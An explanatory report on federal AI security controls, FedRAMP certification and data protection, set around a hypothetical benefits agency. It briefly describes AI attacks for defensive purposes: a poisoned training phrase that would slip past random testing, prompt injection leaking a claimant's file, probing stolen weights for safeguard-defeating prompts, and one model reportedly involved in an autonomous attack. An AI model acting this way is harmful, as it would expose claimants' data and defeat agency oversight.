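The hypothetical benefits agency's system is moderate-impact, which is the level NIST assumes. Five of the outline's controls would change how the agency runs the claims store, classifier, vector index and commercial language model inside its boundary.

**Least privilege (AC-06).** The agency's first version might well have one service account that reads claims, trains the classifier, runs it and searches the index. An intruder who took over that account would gain all of its access. NIST suggests separate identities for training pipelines, running models and monitoring tools, each restricted to particular data and files. The training account could read the claims records and save new weights to a holding area, but not deploy them. The account that runs the classifier could load approved weights and read incoming claims, but not open the rest of the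 store. The agency would also disable the training account between runs, because fine-tuning took only three weeks.

**Baseline configuration (CM-02).** For an ordinary server, this control means keeping a record of approved software versions and settings. For its classifier, the agency would also record the version of the pre-trained model it started from, the libraries, the fine-tuning settings and the fingerprint of the finished weights, and keep a fixed copy of the training records. The claims store changes every night, so without that copy, staff who found a fault in the classifier in June could not tell which records it was trained on in January. The agency can't fingerprint the commercial model, so it would record the provider's version name instead.

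**Impact analysis (CM-04).** NIST warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour. Suppose staff retrain the classifier on last year's claims, and its overall accuracy rises slightly. Before putting it into service, they run the same 5,000 old claims through both versions and find that 60 have moved from the routine queue to the slow one. That might be harmless, but if 50 of the 60 come from one state, there is probably a problem with that state's records that the overall accuracy figure would have hidden.

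SC-07(10), which covers preventing exfiltration, is outside the moderate baseline, so the agency has to choose it. The agency can block the claims store, index and training server from sending data anywhere except to approved destinations. NIST is also concerned about people extracting training data or details of the model through normal use. To limit this, the agency could have the classifier return only "routine" or "needs a closer look", without a percentage that helps an attacker work out whose record was in the training set. It could also cap the number of searches per examiner and regularly test whether a determined user can get around the cap. Under NIST's guidance, the frequency of such tests depends on how sensitive the data is and how critical the system is.

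**Real-time monitoring (SI-04(02)).** The baseline requires automated monitoring tools, but these may cover only the servers. The agency would extend them to the data sets and the model. An alert should go off if an examiner who normally opens 40 case files a day suddenly retrieves 4,000, or if the number of claims going to the slow queue rises sharply. A rise in slow-queue claims could result from tampering, a bad update or a new benefit program that was not in the classifier's training data, so a person has to investigate it.

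These measures would make the weights and claims records much harder to steal or alter, but the agency would still have no control that inspects the commercial model's behaviour from the inside.

### Other NIST publications on AI security

An overlay helps agencies choose and adjust controls for a particular system. Three other NIST publications sound similar but have different uses.

The *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest of them. It applies NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework, a list of security outcomes that any organization can use, to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI in an organization's own defences, and resisting attackers who use AI, while the overlays cover only the first. A security chief could use the Profile to set priorities for a whole department and explain them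 to managers who don't know SP 800-53, but an engineer would still need controls to carry out those priorities.

The Profile is also unfinished. Comments on the December 2025 preliminary draft closed in January 2026, and NIST (2026) prepared proposals for the next draft ahead of an April working session. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page, which carries the new name, still says that comments are under review. According to *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026), participants in January raised concerns about the Profile's stability over time and the need for consistent terms. Both concerns are reasonable because the document may take years to finish.

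SP 800-218A, on secure software development for generative AI and powerful general-purpose models, covers an earlier stage in a model's life. It identifies the security-critical parts of a model and good practices for protecting them during development. An agency that buys a finished model can do little more than ask how the supplier guarded the weights or vetted the training data, but it can use SP 800-218A to ask informed questions. NIST plans to match these practices to SP 800-53 controls in the developer overlay, so that developers already using the catalogue don't need a separate compliance system.

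NIST AI 100-2, the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, sorts attacks on predictive AI into evasion (crafting an input that the model gets wrong), poisoning and privacy breaches, and adds misuse for generative AI. It also covers possible remedies and, as NIST notes, the limitations of some of them. An agency can use the taxonomy to identify what could go wrong before choosing controls. Each entry in the January outline cites the taxonomy's numbers for the attacks it addresses, so a reader can trace a control to the threat that justified it.

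Those numbers may need updating because the January outline relies on the 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*. NIST released a new draft edition (Hamin and colleagues, 2026) on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. In its announcement, NIST (2026) said the draft focuses on attacks on AI agents and indexes them separately.

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticizes the NIST taxonomy, AI 100-2, and several similar lists for covering "only slices" of the threats to AI. Cisco was promoting its own framework, but the criticism is fair to a point. An agency that checked its system only against AI 100-2 would look for attacks on models and could overlook the unpatched server the models run on. SP 800-53 covers server security well, so using both documents fills much of that gap.

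### Are existing controls enough?

NIST's approach assumes that AI is software and that agencies can protect it by adjusting the controls they already have. NIST told prospective attendees of a September 2025 webinar on the overlays that organizations "don't have to start from scratch". AI systems run on ordinary servers, networks and storage, and an attacker who controls those usually controls the model too. Agencies already have SP 800-53 controls in place, along with people and procedures to plan and assess them. The controls are designed to be adapted, with blanks to fill in and enhancements to add, and NIST considers its wider risk management process technology-neutral. If this is right, a separate set of AI rules would duplicate a great deal of work, and agencies would do better to spend the effort on the few areas where AI differs from other software.

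Much of this argument is hard to dispute. Model weights are files, so the defences against their theft are access limits, encryption and monitoring of outbound data. The January outline supports the argument less than it appears to. All eleven of its worked examples are existing controls with their requirements unchanged, but NIST built the outline by matching attacks to the catalogue, so the examples were bound to be existing controls.

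One objection is that a trained model is harder to inspect than a normal program. An engineer can find the lines of code that decide whether a normal program lets clerks open other offices' files. A trained model's behaviour comes instead from a vast number of learned values, and nobody can read a rule off them with the same confidence. Megas and colleagues concede much of this in NIST's own draft, describing AI behaviour as more opaque and harder to predict than that of other computer systems, and its vulnerabilities as harder to identify, verify and diagnose. They add that some vulnerabilities are difficult to fix because they are inherent in the model or its training data.

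The developer of a trained model is often not much better able than the customer to find and fix a fault in it. This weakens one defense of existing controls, which is that inspection was never essential because agencies run plenty of commercial software without seeing its code. With that software, someone at the vendor can read the code, find the faulty line and issue a patch.

Testing has to take the place of inspection, and it gives a narrower kind of assurance. Suppose a classifier makes an error on a randomly chosen claim with probability p. The chance that it gets n such claims right in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives

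p ≈ 3 / n

so after 3,000 claims without an error, the agency can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about one in a thousand. Over two million claims, that would still allow up to 2,000 errors. The figure also holds only for claims like those in the test. Someone who poisoned the training data so that one odd phrase sends a claim straight to the routine queue would be safe from this test, because random claims almost never contain the phrase.

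NIST wants the controls in SP 800-53 to provide both functionality (the strength of a safeguard) and assurance (grounds for confidence in it). An access rule on a file of model weights does about as well on both as an access rule on a spreadsheet. But a control that relies on the model itself to refuse a request may work well most of the time and still give the agency little basis for confidence that it will work next time.

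The other objection is that retraining a model through fine-tuning can shift values throughout it, so the agency may learn little about the new version from tests of the old one. A patch to normal software, by contrast, changes particular files, and developers can usually work out which functions it might affect. Retraining is routine in NIST's own examples, where the organization updates its model after each round of repairs or hires.

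The outline addresses model changes through three controls. Under RA-05, the agency would scan again after a significant change. Under CM-04, it would study the change's effect on behaviour, and under SA-15(01), it would keep the new version out of service until it meets set targets. These controls set when to test, but they can't make the tests more conclusive, and they require more work the more often a model changes. An agency that retrains monthly won't repeat a full security assessment each time, so it has to choose a smaller set of tests and accept that it may choose the wrong ones.

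NIST accepts that AI is different but keeps the same method. Its August 2025 concept paper, as quoted by MeriTalk, calls modern AI systems "predominantly software" but says they bring different security challenges and risks from traditional software. NIST treats these differences as the reason for writing overlays, which can reword a control or add guidance where the standard version falls short. If the catalogue has a gap, NIST can write a new control, and it has asked for proposals.

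The reply succeeds for theft, tampering and excessive access, where an agency can apply a familiar control and check that it works. It is less convincing for learned behaviour, because NIST can write a control requiring a model to resist poisoned data or hostile prompts, but nobody has a dependable way to show that the model does. Until someone does, agencies have good reason to rely more on controls that work even when the model misbehaves. For example, the benefits agency can make sure that the search software never gives the assistant a file the examiner has no right to open, even though it can't prove that the assistant will never try to quote the wrong claimant's file.

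## Cloud certification and contract terms for commercial AI services

The benefits agency runs its own classifier but pays a commercial provider for the language model that drafts its letters. Most of what the agency knows about that provider's security comes from the FedRAMP certification and the contract.

Certification and contract terms both matter because the law on federal information systems usually does not bind a commercial provider directly. According to FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class*, a commercial cloud service is normally a component of an agency's system. Federal system rules apply to the service itself only if the government built it, or if the provider operates it on the government's behalf under an explicit contract. A company that sells the same chatbot to banks and to the Department of Agriculture therefore takes on most of its federal security duties by seeking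 certification or signing a contract.

### What certification leaves to the agency

A certification does not replace the agency's own authorization to operate. The final rules on agency use also require agencies to send FedRAMP a copy of the signed authorization letter (FedRAMP, 2026).

FedRAMP's *Initial Agency Authorization* warns agencies not to start by copying the provider's controls, and sets out the work in five steps. The benefits agency might follow them like this:

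1. Define the use. Examiners will draft letters with the model, nobody will decide claims with it, and the system is moderate-impact.
2. Compare certified services. Staff check which features and outside suppliers each certification covers, and what the agency would have to configure or monitor itself.
3. Read the provider's secure configuration guide. The service has to work with the agency's sign-in system, send usage logs to its monitoring tools and respect its limits on keeping prompts.
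4. Configure the service and test the result. For example, staff confirm that the logs actually arrive.
5. Authorize the system. The official's letter names the approved use, the information involved, the required settings and any restrictions.

People can get the second step wrong because the certified version of an AI product may differ from the one they know. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* states that the FedRAMP version does not initially include every commercial feature. An examiner who opens the commercial version to get a missing feature is no longer using the certified service.

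FedRAMP presumes that a certification package is adequate, so an agency may not require more information from the provider unless the agency head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. Agency staff can still ask clarifying questions. The rule spares providers from answering separate questionnaires from many agencies, but it also makes it harder for an agency to investigate something FedRAMP does not cover, such as the origin of a model's training data.

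Providers must also report to their agency customers every quarter. FedRAMP's May preview of the rules would have required agencies to review each report and agree on a monitoring plan with the provider. The final rules only recommend the review and omit the plan.

### Rev5 and 20x

Providers can reach certification by two paths. The older one, Rev5, is named after the fifth revision of SP 800-53. The provider documents how it implements a set list of controls and hires an independent assessor to check them. Usually an agency sponsor also authorizes the service before FedRAMP certifies it, so a company new to government has to find one agency to sponsor it before others can reuse the work. For Class B, the lowest class on this path, FedRAMP (2026) lists about 155 controls and enhancements.

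GSA announced 20x, the newer FedRAMP path, in March 2025. It needs no agency sponsor, and the provider demonstrates results, which FedRAMP calls Key Security Indicators, instead of describing its controls one by one. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists 46 of them in ten groups, from staff training to recovery planning. One covers signing in without passwords where feasible, and another covers using cryptography to check the integrity of machines and software. Nearly all of them list related SP 800-53 controls, so an agency can connect the provider's evidence to its own security plan.

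To show that its sign-in process is secure, a Rev5 provider might write a page about its procedures, and the assessor would interview administrators and sample some accounts. A 20x provider might instead run a nightly script that checks whether each account uses an approved sign-in method, then publishes the results in a file that the agency's software can read.

In the pilots, FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* rules required providers to state pass/fail criteria for each indicator, the resources they would check and how often the automated checks would run. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, reports that the second pilot required automated validation for at least 70% of the indicators. Scripts can't measure some indicators well, such as executive support for the provider's security goals.

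The paths are becoming more alike. From 1 January 2027, Rev5 applicants must also supply machine-readable files in JSON, a plain-text format, and must have verified the contents within the previous seven days. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027 and plans to end existing Rev5 certifications by 31 December 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* (2026).

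### The pilots

FedRAMP tested 20x before opening it to everyone. Its *Timeline* lists an initial 12 low-impact authorizations from 26 submissions in the first phase, which ended in September 2025. The second phase, at the moderate level, ran from November 2025 to March 2026 and produced an initial 8 authorizations from 14 qualifying submissions.

These figures work out to 46% and 57%, but they are not pass rates, because FedRAMP expected to approve more of the submissions later. The second-phase participants were also atypical, because FedRAMP admitted only companies that had passed the first phase, AI services with priority status, and a few critical tools such as compliance software (FedRAMP, 2026).

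The pilots are good evidence that capable, motivated companies can produce live security data, but much weaker evidence that reviewers using this data will spot an insecure service. FedRAMP could have tested this by putting the same services through both kinds of review and comparing what each missed, but its recap describes no such test.

### Certification classes

In June, FedRAMP released its Consolidated Rules for 2026, which replaced the low, moderate and high labels with four classes. The rules already apply to new 20x certifications and become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027, with grace periods for some rules. FedRAMP publishes a guide to the uses for which each class is probably adequate, and it set out the opening dates in a July update (FedRAMP, 2026).

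| Class | Replaces | Probably adequate for | 20x applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | FedRAMP Ready, a preliminary status | Pilots, testing and negligible-risk work, such as processing public information | Open since 3 August 2026 |
| B | Low | Most low-impact systems, and some others with extra safeguards | Open since 31 August 2026 |
| C | Moderate | Most low- and moderate-impact systems, and some high-impact ones with extra safeguards | Open since 31 August 2026 |
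| D | High | Most unclassified systems at any impact level | Pilot planned for late 2026 |

A FedRAMP class indicates how much evidence the provider has agreed to supply and how often, not how secure the service is. FedRAMP says that many providers with excellent security will pay only for Class A or B because higher classes cost more to maintain.

FedRAMP's classes are easy to misread as levels of security. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the new rules, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), describes them that way. FedRAMP contributes to the confusion because it also tells agencies that they can use the class to gauge quickly how much a provider has invested in security.

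The benefits agency's system is moderate-impact, so a Class C service is the natural choice. The agency could justify a Class B service if it added its own safeguards, such as removing names and Social Security numbers from passages before sending them to the model.

FedRAMP's Class A would suit only a short trial with public information. A provider can qualify for it with a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor describes how well a company's controls worked over a period of months. FedRAMP intends the class to be temporary and will not accept outside frameworks such as SOC 2 for the higher classes. Agencies should not authorize a Class A service for more than 12 months unless the provider is actively seeking a higher class.

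FedRAMP also plans a pilot for cloud services that agencies run for one another, according to Comply Defense's *FedRAMP Class G*. That could eventually cover shared government AI platforms.

### Incident deadlines

Providers previously had one hour to report any security incident. Under FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication* (2026), the deadline depends on the certification class and on a severity rating from N1 to N5:

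- N1: a minimal effect on one or more agencies
- N2: a narrow effect on one or more agencies
- N3: a disruptive effect on one agency
- N4: a debilitating effect on one agency, or a disruptive effect on several
- N5: a debilitating effect on more than one agency

A provider that does not promptly estimate the severity must treat the incident as N5.

| Class | First report, N3 to N5 | First report, N2 | First report, N1 | Updates, N3 to N5 | Final report after recovery, N3 to N5 |
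|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 hours | 1 business day | 1 business day | 1 business day | 3 business days |
| B | 6 hours | 1 business day | 1 business day | 1 business day | 3 business days |
| C | 1 hour | 24 hours | 1 business day | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| D | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour | 3 hours | 3 hours |

For Class A, FedRAMP only recommends the first report and the updates, but it requires the final report.

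For many services, the new incident reporting rules are looser than the old one, despite the attention given to the 15-minute deadline. A Class B provider now has six hours to report even a debilitating incident. However, the stricter old rule probably had limited effect, because most providers were not following the old procedures properly, according to FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures* (2026).

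The reporting period begins when the provider identifies a reportable incident, so a provider that takes three months to notice a break-in can still meet a one-hour deadline.

An incident is reportable if it affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. Providers report outages separately, on a status page. The definition would clearly cover a prompt injection that led the benefits agency's assistant to reveal a claimant's file to an outsider. It probably would not cover the theft of only the commercial model's weights, because those belong to the company and no agency data would be lost. However, the thief could then study the model privately to look for prompts that defeat its safeguards.

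The rules already apply to new 20x certifications. Holders of existing ones must adopt them starting in January 2027, with grace periods that extend further into that year.

### New models under an existing certification

FedRAMP certifies the service through which agencies use a model, and the provider can replace the model inside it. When OpenAI's service reached the moderate level on 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.5 among the models available to agencies. Kelley (2026) reported that by early August agencies could use the newer GPT-5.6 models through the same certified service. One of those models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack weeks earlier.

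What agencies learn about such a change depends on how the provider classifies it. Davis Wright Tremaine describes three categories:

- A routine recurring change needs no notice.
- An adaptive change, which brings no substantial new risk, needs notice within 10 business days after the provider finishes it.
- A transformative change, which brings risks that someone must assess in depth, needs notice 30 business days before it starts, final plans 10 business days before, and two further notices afterwards.

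None of the three definitions mentions AI models. A provider could reasonably call a small model update adaptive, and the benefits agency might then learn two weeks later that a different model had been writing its letters. The agency therefore has good reason to repeat its own tests whenever the recorded version name changes.

### The AI fast track

On 18 August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) began giving priority to conversational AI services meant for routine use by federal workers. The federal Chief Information Officers Council had urgently asked for this six days earlier. A service had to meet five criteria:

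- It offers business features such as single sign-on, automatic account management, role-based access and real-time analytics.
- It guarantees that customer data stays separate and protected, and that "any model information from training on customer data" stays in the customer's environment unless the customer authorizes its release.
- At least five large agencies want it, or the council specifically recommends it.
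- Agencies can buy it through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts.
- It can meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance.

The promise about training still allows a provider to train a model on an agency's data, as long as what the model learns stays in that agency's environment. If the benefits agency asked a provider to fine-tune a model on its case files, the provider could not offer that model to an insurance company without the agency's permission. The promise covers only the customer's data, not the far larger body of text on which the company originally trained the model. It was a condition only for priority, so other certified services did not have to meet it.

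Priority services still had to meet the pilot's submission requirements, but they got extra help and could apply outside the usual window. GSA warned in its announcement that the intense focus on these services would affect the timelines of FedRAMP's other projects.

OpenAI was the first company to receive priority, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use*. It planned to finish certification by early November 2025, but FedRAMP's marketplace lists its certification date as 9 January 2026. A long lapse in government funding that autumn delayed the second pilot and may also explain much of OpenAI's delay.

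### AI services with certification

Perplexity, whose product answers questions by searching the web, was the first company to earn a Class C certification under the full 2026 rules (Will, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, 3 November 2026). At the time, other leading AI services still held certifications from the pilots or were waiting to be certified.

| Service | 20x status in early November 2026 |
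|---|---|
| Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform | Class C under the full rules |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform | Class C from the pilot |
| Google's Gemini for Government | Class B from the pilot |
| Anthropic | In process |

Perplexity had moved up quickly from Class B, where an earlier FedRAMP marketplace entry, *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform*, listed it as of February. Across all kinds of cloud service, Will counted seven Class A certifications, 12 pilot certifications in Class B and about 14 in Class C. Nearly 100 more products had begun the process, and no product had reached Class D through 20x.

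A service can also hold a Rev5 certification. A sales sheet from the reseller Carahsoft advertises Anthropic's Claude for Government as having FedRAMP High authorization. An agency should confirm such a claim in the FedRAMP marketplace and check that the entry covers the exact version it plans to buy.

GSA lists Gemini for Government at $0.47 per agency until February 2027 and ChatGPT Enterprise at a 50% discount on usage until December 2028. GSA negotiated these as commercial terms, and a government price does not mean that a service is certified. The low prices make it tempting for an office to start using a service before anyone has authorized it.

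How many agencies have done the authorization work is unclear. The marketplace record for ChatGPT listed a single authorization letter. In a passage that Will quotes, FedRAMP describes "wide-scale usage across government" of the pilot services but admits that it lacks the data to show this. Some agencies may have signed letters without submitting them, and others may be using the services without the required authorization.

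### Does speed weaken the review?

FedRAMP approved 144 services in fiscal year 2025, nearly three a week, and wants to certify thousands. Critics worry that a small team working at that speed can't examine each service closely. The team is also fairly new. According to FedRAMP's July update, a significant portion of its federal staff are now alumni of the U.S. Digital Corps, a fellowship for early-career technologists.

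*Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) describes the best-documented failure of the old process, FedRAMP's approval of GCC High, a Microsoft cloud product for sensitive government data. For years, Microsoft had failed to explain fully how it protected data moving between servers. FedRAMP authorized the product despite reviewers' "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture", which an internal government report from late 2024 attributed to poor documentation.

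FedRAMP's reformers can cite this case as evidence that years of paperwork can leave the basic question unanswered, while critics can cite it as evidence that the program will approve a service its own experts can't vouch for. Dudley and Burke also point to a conflict of interest, because the company under review hires and pays its assessor. The 20x path keeps that arrangement.

FedRAMP's main reply is that live evidence is better than annual paperwork. In its recap of the second pilot, it celebrates the end of "racing to complete paperwork just before an audit". FedRAMP also disputes that the program has moved too fast, noting that more than 17 months passed between the announcement of 20x and the first Class A certification.

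The argument for live evidence is convincing when a secure service later becomes less secure. If an administrator turns off a protection in February, a month after the yearly assessment, a nightly check could reveal it the next morning. Under the old process, nobody outside the company might notice until the following January. In addition to automated checks, FedRAMP will require providers to include every indicator in an annual independent assessment from January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity's Platform as Class C Certified* (2026).

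FedRAMP's approach gives less assurance that controls are tested thoroughly. The provider largely decides how to prove that it meets each indicator, and a badly designed check can pass every night for years while missing problems. A capable assessor should catch this, but according to FedRAMP's recap, assessors in the second pilot were unsure how deep and broad their testing should be. Live evidence is also useful only if someone reviews it, and the final rules no longer require agencies to look at the quarterly reports.

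20x will probably detect a security lapse sooner than Rev5 did. The first full certifications are too recent to show whether it is as good at rejecting services that were never secure.

### Promises about agency data

Certification rules contain little about what a company may do with the text agencies send it, so agencies deal with this mainly in contracts. OMB's April 2025 memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, requires contracts to permanently prohibit vendors from using non-public agency data, or outputs based on it, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent.

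GSA has since written its own clause, which goes further. The three promises about training overlap, but they are not the same.

| Source | What it restricts | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI fast track | Releasing what a model learned from a customer's data | Services that received priority |
| M-25-22 | Training public or commercial AI on non-public agency data and outputs | Agencies' AI contracts |
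| GSA clause, June 2026 draft | Training or improving the contractor's models with government data, or using the data for marketing, sales or strategy | GSA contracts under which a language model processes government data |

An agency would find it very hard to tell whether a company had broken any of these promises. The benefits agency could include a few invented claimants in its prompts and later test whether the company's new models reproduce their names. If one did, that would be strong evidence of a breach. If none did, the company might still have trained on the data, because models don't reproduce everything they are trained on.

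### GSA's clause for language models

At the start of October 2026, GSA issued its previously proposed clause as a deviation, which lets an agency depart from its normal purchasing regulation before completing a formal rule (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Formal rulemaking is still to come, so the terms could change again.

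GSA published the first draft of the clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March. It covered AI in general and would have banned foreign AI components and given the government a licence to use the AI for any lawful purpose. After strong objections from industry, GSA published a narrower draft in June that covered only large language models.

Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, set out the June terms. GSA made further changes before October, so a contracting officer should work from the issued text. Besides the limits on training, the June draft required a contractor to:

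- keep government data logically separate from other customers' data, limit human access to it, and securely delete it when the contract ends
- report incidents to CISA and the contracting officer within 72 hours, send daily updates and preserve logs for 90 days
- give at least 30 days' notice before adding, replacing or materially changing a language model
- make sure the model can summarize its reasoning from input to output in a form that the government can audit

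The notice period would help with silent model changes. FedRAMP may allow a provider to announce a new model after the fact, but this contract term would give the benefits agency a month to run its tests first. The 72-hour incident deadline adds less, because FedRAMP's rules already require a Class C provider to report a serious incident within an hour. It matters mainly for contractors that those rules do not cover.

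A consulting firm on a GSA contract might use a commercial language model to summarize case files for a benefits agency. The agency did not buy an AI service and may not know that the firm is using one. The June draft of GSA's data-safeguarding clause could still apply, because government data would be passing through a language model. The draft excluded models built into common products such as word processors, and models whose role is incidental to the contract. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) points out that the draft never defined "incidental". If the contract set no date, the draft also gave contractors up to 120 days after starting work to disclose which models they use, so the firm could finish a three-month project before the agency learned that a model had processed its files.

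Pullin and colleagues object on practical grounds that the draft made contractors responsible for AI companies further down the supply chain, some of which have no contract with the government and may not know they are supporting a federal project. A small consulting firm has little power to make a large AI company change its terms. GSA divided the duties among four roles (developer, operator, integrator and service provider), but this helps only if the AI company accepts its duties.

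Large companies, including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, also objected in August to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to a requirement that models follow "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). By October, there was some relief among earlier critics, but they still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*).

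### The end of the common attestation

OMB dropped a general software requirement while GSA was adding contract terms for AI. Agencies previously had to get a standard form from software producers, in which each company vouched for its own secure development practices. Memorandum M-26-05 ended that requirement in January 2026. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes OMB's complaint that the old process "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments".

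Agencies must still keep complete inventories of their software and hardware, and they must now write assurance policies that suit their own risks. They can keep using the old form, and they can also write contracts that require a software bill of materials (a list of a product's components) on request. For cloud services, OMB advises agencies that choose this option to ask for a list of what is running in the live environment.

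Agencies have lost a standard form on which companies made statements about themselves. The form was not an inspection, but an agency could later hold a false statement against the company. The benefits agency now has to decide for itself what to ask an AI vendor, and a small agency may not have anyone who knows which questions matter.

### Defence contracts

The Defense Department is developing its own requirements. According to Chambers (2026), sections 1512 and 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 required a department-wide review of cybersecurity requirements for AI applications, which will probably lead to changes in the department's contracting regulation. Section 1512 concerns the department's own policy for securing AI, and section 1513 concerns security requirements for the companies that supply AI to the department.

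These sections do not bind civilian agencies or their vendors, but they may still affect both. A company that sells the same model to the military and to a benefits agency may find it cheaper to protect that model to a single standard.

### The vendor's training pipeline

An agency can collect all of this evidence and still know almost nothing about how the provider made its model. FedRAMP's assessment can exclude the provider's training computers if no agency data reaches them, even though those computers produced the model the agency uses.

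None of the 46 Key Security Indicators mentions AI models, training data or weights, but some apply indirectly. For example, an indicator about restricting network traffic should make it harder to steal weights from the servers that run the model. In October 2026, FedRAMP linked its indicators to more SP 800-53 controls. The linked controls now include two of the six that NIST's January outline would add to the moderate baseline for predictive AI: SC-07(10), on preventing exfiltration, and SA-11(02), on developers' threat modelling. They still don't include SR-04, on provenance, which is the most relevant control for finding out where training data came from.

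The contract terms do not fill this gap. M-25-22 and the GSA clause restrict what a vendor does with agency data, but the model's original training happened before the agency signed anything. The June draft of the clause required contractors to name the model and its developer, which is useful, but not to describe the training data. A software bill of materials would normally list code libraries, so a poisoned data set would not appear in it.

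The benefits agency may know from these documents that its provider's staff sign in securely, that the servers are patched and that the provider will report a serious incident within an hour. But it won't learn from them who could alter the training data, whether anyone checked it for planted examples, or how many people could have copied or replaced the weights before the company moved them to the certified service. The agency can ask about these things before signing, and a vendor that wants the contract may well answer. The answers would still be the vendor's own account, so the agency has good reason to have an examiner read every letter before it goes out.

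## Protecting training data and federal data repositories

An agency can't inspect the data used to train a commercial model, but it can protect its own data. The benefits agency's claims store holds records on two million people. Someone could steal the records, or alter them unnoticed so that the next model is trained on false examples. Someone authorized to use two sets of records separately could also combine them and learn things that nobody approved.

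A control that stops one of these harms may do nothing about another. Encryption, for example, does not restrict an analyst who has permission to read both data sets.

| Harm | Controls that address it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Encryption, access by role and purpose, masked copies, secure deletion | An intruder takes over an account that has access |
| Silent alteration | Signed hashes, provenance records, separate raw, cleaned and training copies | The records were false when they arrived |
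| Unauthorized combination | Access by purpose, separate storage areas, different pseudonyms in each data set | A person with access to both data sets matches them by hand |

The main federal advice on these problems is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the NSA wrote with CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends ten practices, from tracking where data came from to erasing old drives. None of them is compulsory, and the CISA alert that announced the guidance, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), only "encouraged" agencies to review it. However, several of the practices, such as limiting access and encrypting stored data, overlap with controls in the moderate baseline, which agencies have to apply.

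### Theft

The guidance recommends encrypting data in storage, in transit and during processing. Encryption works well against someone who obtains a disk, a backup or network traffic without the key, but poorly against an intruder who has taken over an account, because the database decrypts records for any account with permission to read them. The harm then depends on how much that account can read.

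Agencies can limit access by role, which gives people the data their job requires, or by purpose, which also takes account of their current task. A data scientist at the benefits agency might need half a million claims, without names or bank details, to train the classifier, and a few complete files to help with fraud cases. If the agency issued a separate account for each task, an intruder who stole the training account would get the half million claims without the names or bank details.

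The guidance suggests removing the names by masking, which replaces sensitive values with realistic invented ones. Masking suits the classifier because a claimant's name shouldn't affect how the agency sorts a claim. But it does not make the records anonymous, because a rare diagnosis, an injury date and a small town may together identify someone.

The guidance also covers federated learning, in which several offices train a shared model without pooling their records. Each office trains on its own data and sends back only changes to the model. The NSA and its partners warn that the computing power needed for privacy techniques like this can limit their use.

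The guidance recommends that AI output generally have the same classification as the input. This makes sense for a letter about a claimant's disability, but applied literally, it would also give a count of claims by state the same classification as the case files. An agency that wants to publish such counts needs a documented way to lower their classification.

### Raw, cleaned and training copies

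Keeping data in separate copies limits both theft and tampering. The benefits agency could keep three:

- The raw copy contains the records exactly as they arrived. Only the nightly import can add to it, and nobody can edit it.
- The cleaned copy has duplicates removed, errors corrected and names masked. Only the cleaning software can write to it.
- The training copy is a fixed selection for one training run. The training account can read it but not change it.

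If a faulty cleaning script turns every missing income into zero, staff can correct the script and rebuild the cleaned copy from the raw one. If the script had overwritten the only copy, staff could not tell people with no income from people who left the box blank.

The guidance similarly recommends storing each lasting change as a new entry, with a note of what changed, instead of overwriting the old one.

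But every extra copy is another thing to steal. The agency can't simply delete the training copy after the run, because that copy is part of its configuration records. It could replace the copy with a list of the selected records and the exact version of the cleaning script, then rebuild the copy from the raw data if anyone needs it.

### How a signature chain detects changes

SI-07, the integrity control in NIST's catalogue, relies on fingerprints of files. The technical name for such a fingerprint is a hash. The guidance recommends combining hashes with digital signatures in an append-only ledger, a log to which people can add entries but from which they can't remove any. For the claims store, it could work like this:

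1. Each night, the import software computes the hash of the new batch of records, *h*ₙ = H(batch *n*).
2. The software writes a ledger entry with notes on where the batch came from and who approved it. It then computes a hash for the entry that also covers the previous entry, *e*ₙ = H(*e*ₙ₋₁, *h*ₙ, notes).
3. A separate signing service signs *e*ₙ with a private key that only this service can use. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but they can't produce a new one.
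4. The service sends a copy of the signed entry to another office.
5. Before a training run, the training software recomputes every hash from the records themselves and compares the final result with the signed one.
6. If the two differ, training stops and staff look for the first entry that doesn't match.

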